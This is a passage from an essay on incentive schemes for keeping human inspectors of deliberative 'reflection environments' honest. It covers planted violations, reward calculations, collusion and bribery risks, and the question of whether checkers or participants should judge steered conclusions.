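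Ann solves this by taking money from the till herself on some nights, without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't be sure of his pay unless he counts the money. Versions of this are common. American airport security adds images of bombs to the screens baggage inspectors watch, and police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see who handed them in.

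Suppose an inspector has to read each briefing paper before participants see it, and a proper reading takes time and effort he values at 100. Someone secretly deletes an important argument from 5% of the papers and restores it after the inspection. If the inspector earns money only by finding these deletions, the reward for each must be at least 100/0.05 = 2,000 to make reading worthwhile. If he approves all 1,000 papers in a year, he has approved about 50 that the person who made the deletions knows were faulty.

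He could collect that reward by reporting a deletion in every paper without reading any, so the planter also pays him for correctly reporting that an untouched paper is clean. This second reward must be at least 100/0.95, or about 105. The table gives his average result per paper with both rewards at their minimum.

| What the inspector does | Earned on planted papers | Earned on untouched papers | Cost of reading | Left over |
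|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports truthfully | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always reports a deletion, unread | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always reports "clean", unread | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

All three choices leave him equally well off. Raising both rewards by a tenth makes honest reading the best choice, leaving him 120 compared with 110 for either kind of cheating. A simpler option is to require him to name the missing argument, which he could hardly do without reading. The 2,000 reward would then cover his costs by itself. If fewer violations are planted, each reward has to be larger. At 1%, it would have to be 10,000.

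The scheme also catches real violations, but only if the inspector cannot distinguish them from planted ones. Suppose the director's staff have slanted another 2% of papers. When the inspector finds a deletion, there is a 5 in 7 chance that it was planted and is worth 2,000, so he reports it. But if planted deletions look different, he will recognise the real ones and call those papers clean, because that earns him 105. The planter should therefore pay for confirmed real violations as well.

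Rahman also addresses the regress. If the inspector finds a shortcut that changes what he reports, the planter can set rewards that make it unprofitable. If the shortcut would never change his reports, he is still doing the job and nobody needs to stop him. The same reasoning applies to a shortcut within the shortcut. Rahman's model has only finitely many ways to do the job, so the sequence must end.

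### Who does the planting?

Ann's scheme depends on her keeping her promise to pay, although she could save 2,000 by denying that she took the money. An archivist could prevent this by publishing a code for the list of planted violations before the inspection and revealing the list afterwards.

Rahman shows that in one version of the contract, nobody needs to monitor the person in Ann's position. The payments between the workers and their monitor always add up to zero, so she gains nothing by lying about what she planted. But this assumes she cares only about money. A commissioner with an opinion about animal farming could delete only the arguments it agreed with, and the inspector would learn to defend those more carefully than the others. People who disagree with one another should therefore share the planting.

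Rahman calls vulnerability to collusion a notable weakness of his contracts. If the planter tells the inspector which papers are faulty, the inspector can collect every reward without reading anything. At 1,000 papers a year, that saves the inspector work worth 100,000, and the two can share the savings. Using two planters who keep their lists from each other would make collusion harder, since an inspector with only one list would keep missing the other planter's deletions.

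The director might also bribe the inspector to keep quiet. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) finds that varying a monitor's rewards at random, and telling only the monitor what they are, can help. A director who knows that honesty is worth 2,000 to the inspector can offer slightly more. If it might be worth either 2,000 or 6,000, a small bribe may fail and a large one is expensive. Whether random rewards are the best choice depends on what each side already knows about the other.

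### Checking the procedure or the result

All these schemes need a known answer to check against. Ann knows whether she took the money, and the planter knows which argument is missing. But to plant a false moral conclusion, someone must first decide which moral conclusions are false, and people enter a reflection environment because they disagree or are unsure about that.

Whoever tests the inspectors could plant cases that almost everyone considers settled, such as an argument for slavery. These would show whether the inspectors were paying attention, but not whether they could judge a question on which thoughtful people disagree. If the tester added harder cases, the inspectors would learn to give the tester's answers. A chain of checkers who judge results therefore passes much of an administrator's steering power to whoever sets the standard at the top, rather than removing it.

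Suppose 100 environments are used to consider a principle. Of the 80 fair ones, half end in endorsement and half in rejection. In the other 20, directors steered participants into endorsing the principle. One checker throws out every endorsement because she thinks the principle is wrong, and another throws out every rejection because he thinks the principle is right. A third looks only at procedure and finds fault with 70% of the steered environments and 5% of the fair ones.

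| Checker | Fair results rejected | Steered results rejected | Results that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the principle | 40 | 20 | 40 refusals |
| Supports the principle | 40 | 0 | 60 endorsements |
| Checks procedure | 4 | 14 | 44 endorsements, 38 refusals |

The checker who opposes the principle catches every steered result, but she also throws out 40 honest ones. The procedural checker misses six steered results but leaves the balance of opinion close to what it was in the fair environments.

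Those figures assume that procedural checks work fairly well. If the checks caught only 10% of the steering, 18 steered results would remain. Procedures also reflect values. Giving two sides equal time, for example, frames the question as having two sides, and every environment could follow that rule while leaving out a third view.

A checker could detect some problems without deciding which conclusion is right. They could ask whether participants know the relevant facts and can explain the opposing view in a way its supporters accept. If most participants endorse a principle and none can explain why anybody rejects it, something has probably gone wrong with the information they received. People will argue about which facts are relevant, but they have better ways to settle that than to settle what is valuable.

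### Can participants be the final judges?

Participants have a strong claim to the final say, because the values are theirs and they know more about daily life in the environment than any inspector. But the administrator has influenced the judgement they would use. Plato anticipated part of this problem. In explaining how guardians might lose their convictions, he says that argument can strip people of beliefs "unawares", much as time makes them forget.

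He also describes how a city might gain its members' approval. Socrates proposes a myth in which the earth itself formed the citizens and a god mixed gold into those fit to rule. He hopes even the rulers will believe it. Glaucon doubts that the first generation will, but he expects their descendants to. Those later rulers would sincerely endorse the city, partly because its founders had invented a story for them.

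Approval is evidence of fairness only if steered participants would approve less often than others. Suppose 20 of the same 100 environments are steered, and participants approve of the process in 90% of the fair ones and 90% of the steered ones. Then 20% of the approved environments are steered, the same share as before anyone asked. If steering makes people feel more certain and they approve in 95% of the steered environments, the share rises to about 21%.

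Asking participants again after they go home should help with influence that fades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the effect of a single persuasive conversation had mostly faded within five to ten months. But the effects of months of steering could last much longer, and by the time participants were asked again, they would also have been exposed to the persuaders the environment kept out.

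A newly drawn group of people who had never entered the environment could instead read the records and judge. The administrator would not have shaped them, but they might reject a real insight because they had not done the thinking that led to it. They would also come from the outside world, whose influence the environment was meant to exclude.

Neither participants nor outsiders can safely be the final judge alone, but each group can have a limited veto. Participants should be able to reject any conclusion that an administrator presents as theirs. A view they reject is not their considered view, although the rejection would not prove that anyone had steered them. Outsiders should be able to cancel a conclusion if someone broke the procedure, even if every participant is happy with it. Neither group should be able to write a replacement, because that would give it the administrator's power.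 If either uses its veto, there is no conclusion until a new group has considered the question. The two vetoes could block good conclusions for years, and they would still let through an error that both groups shared.
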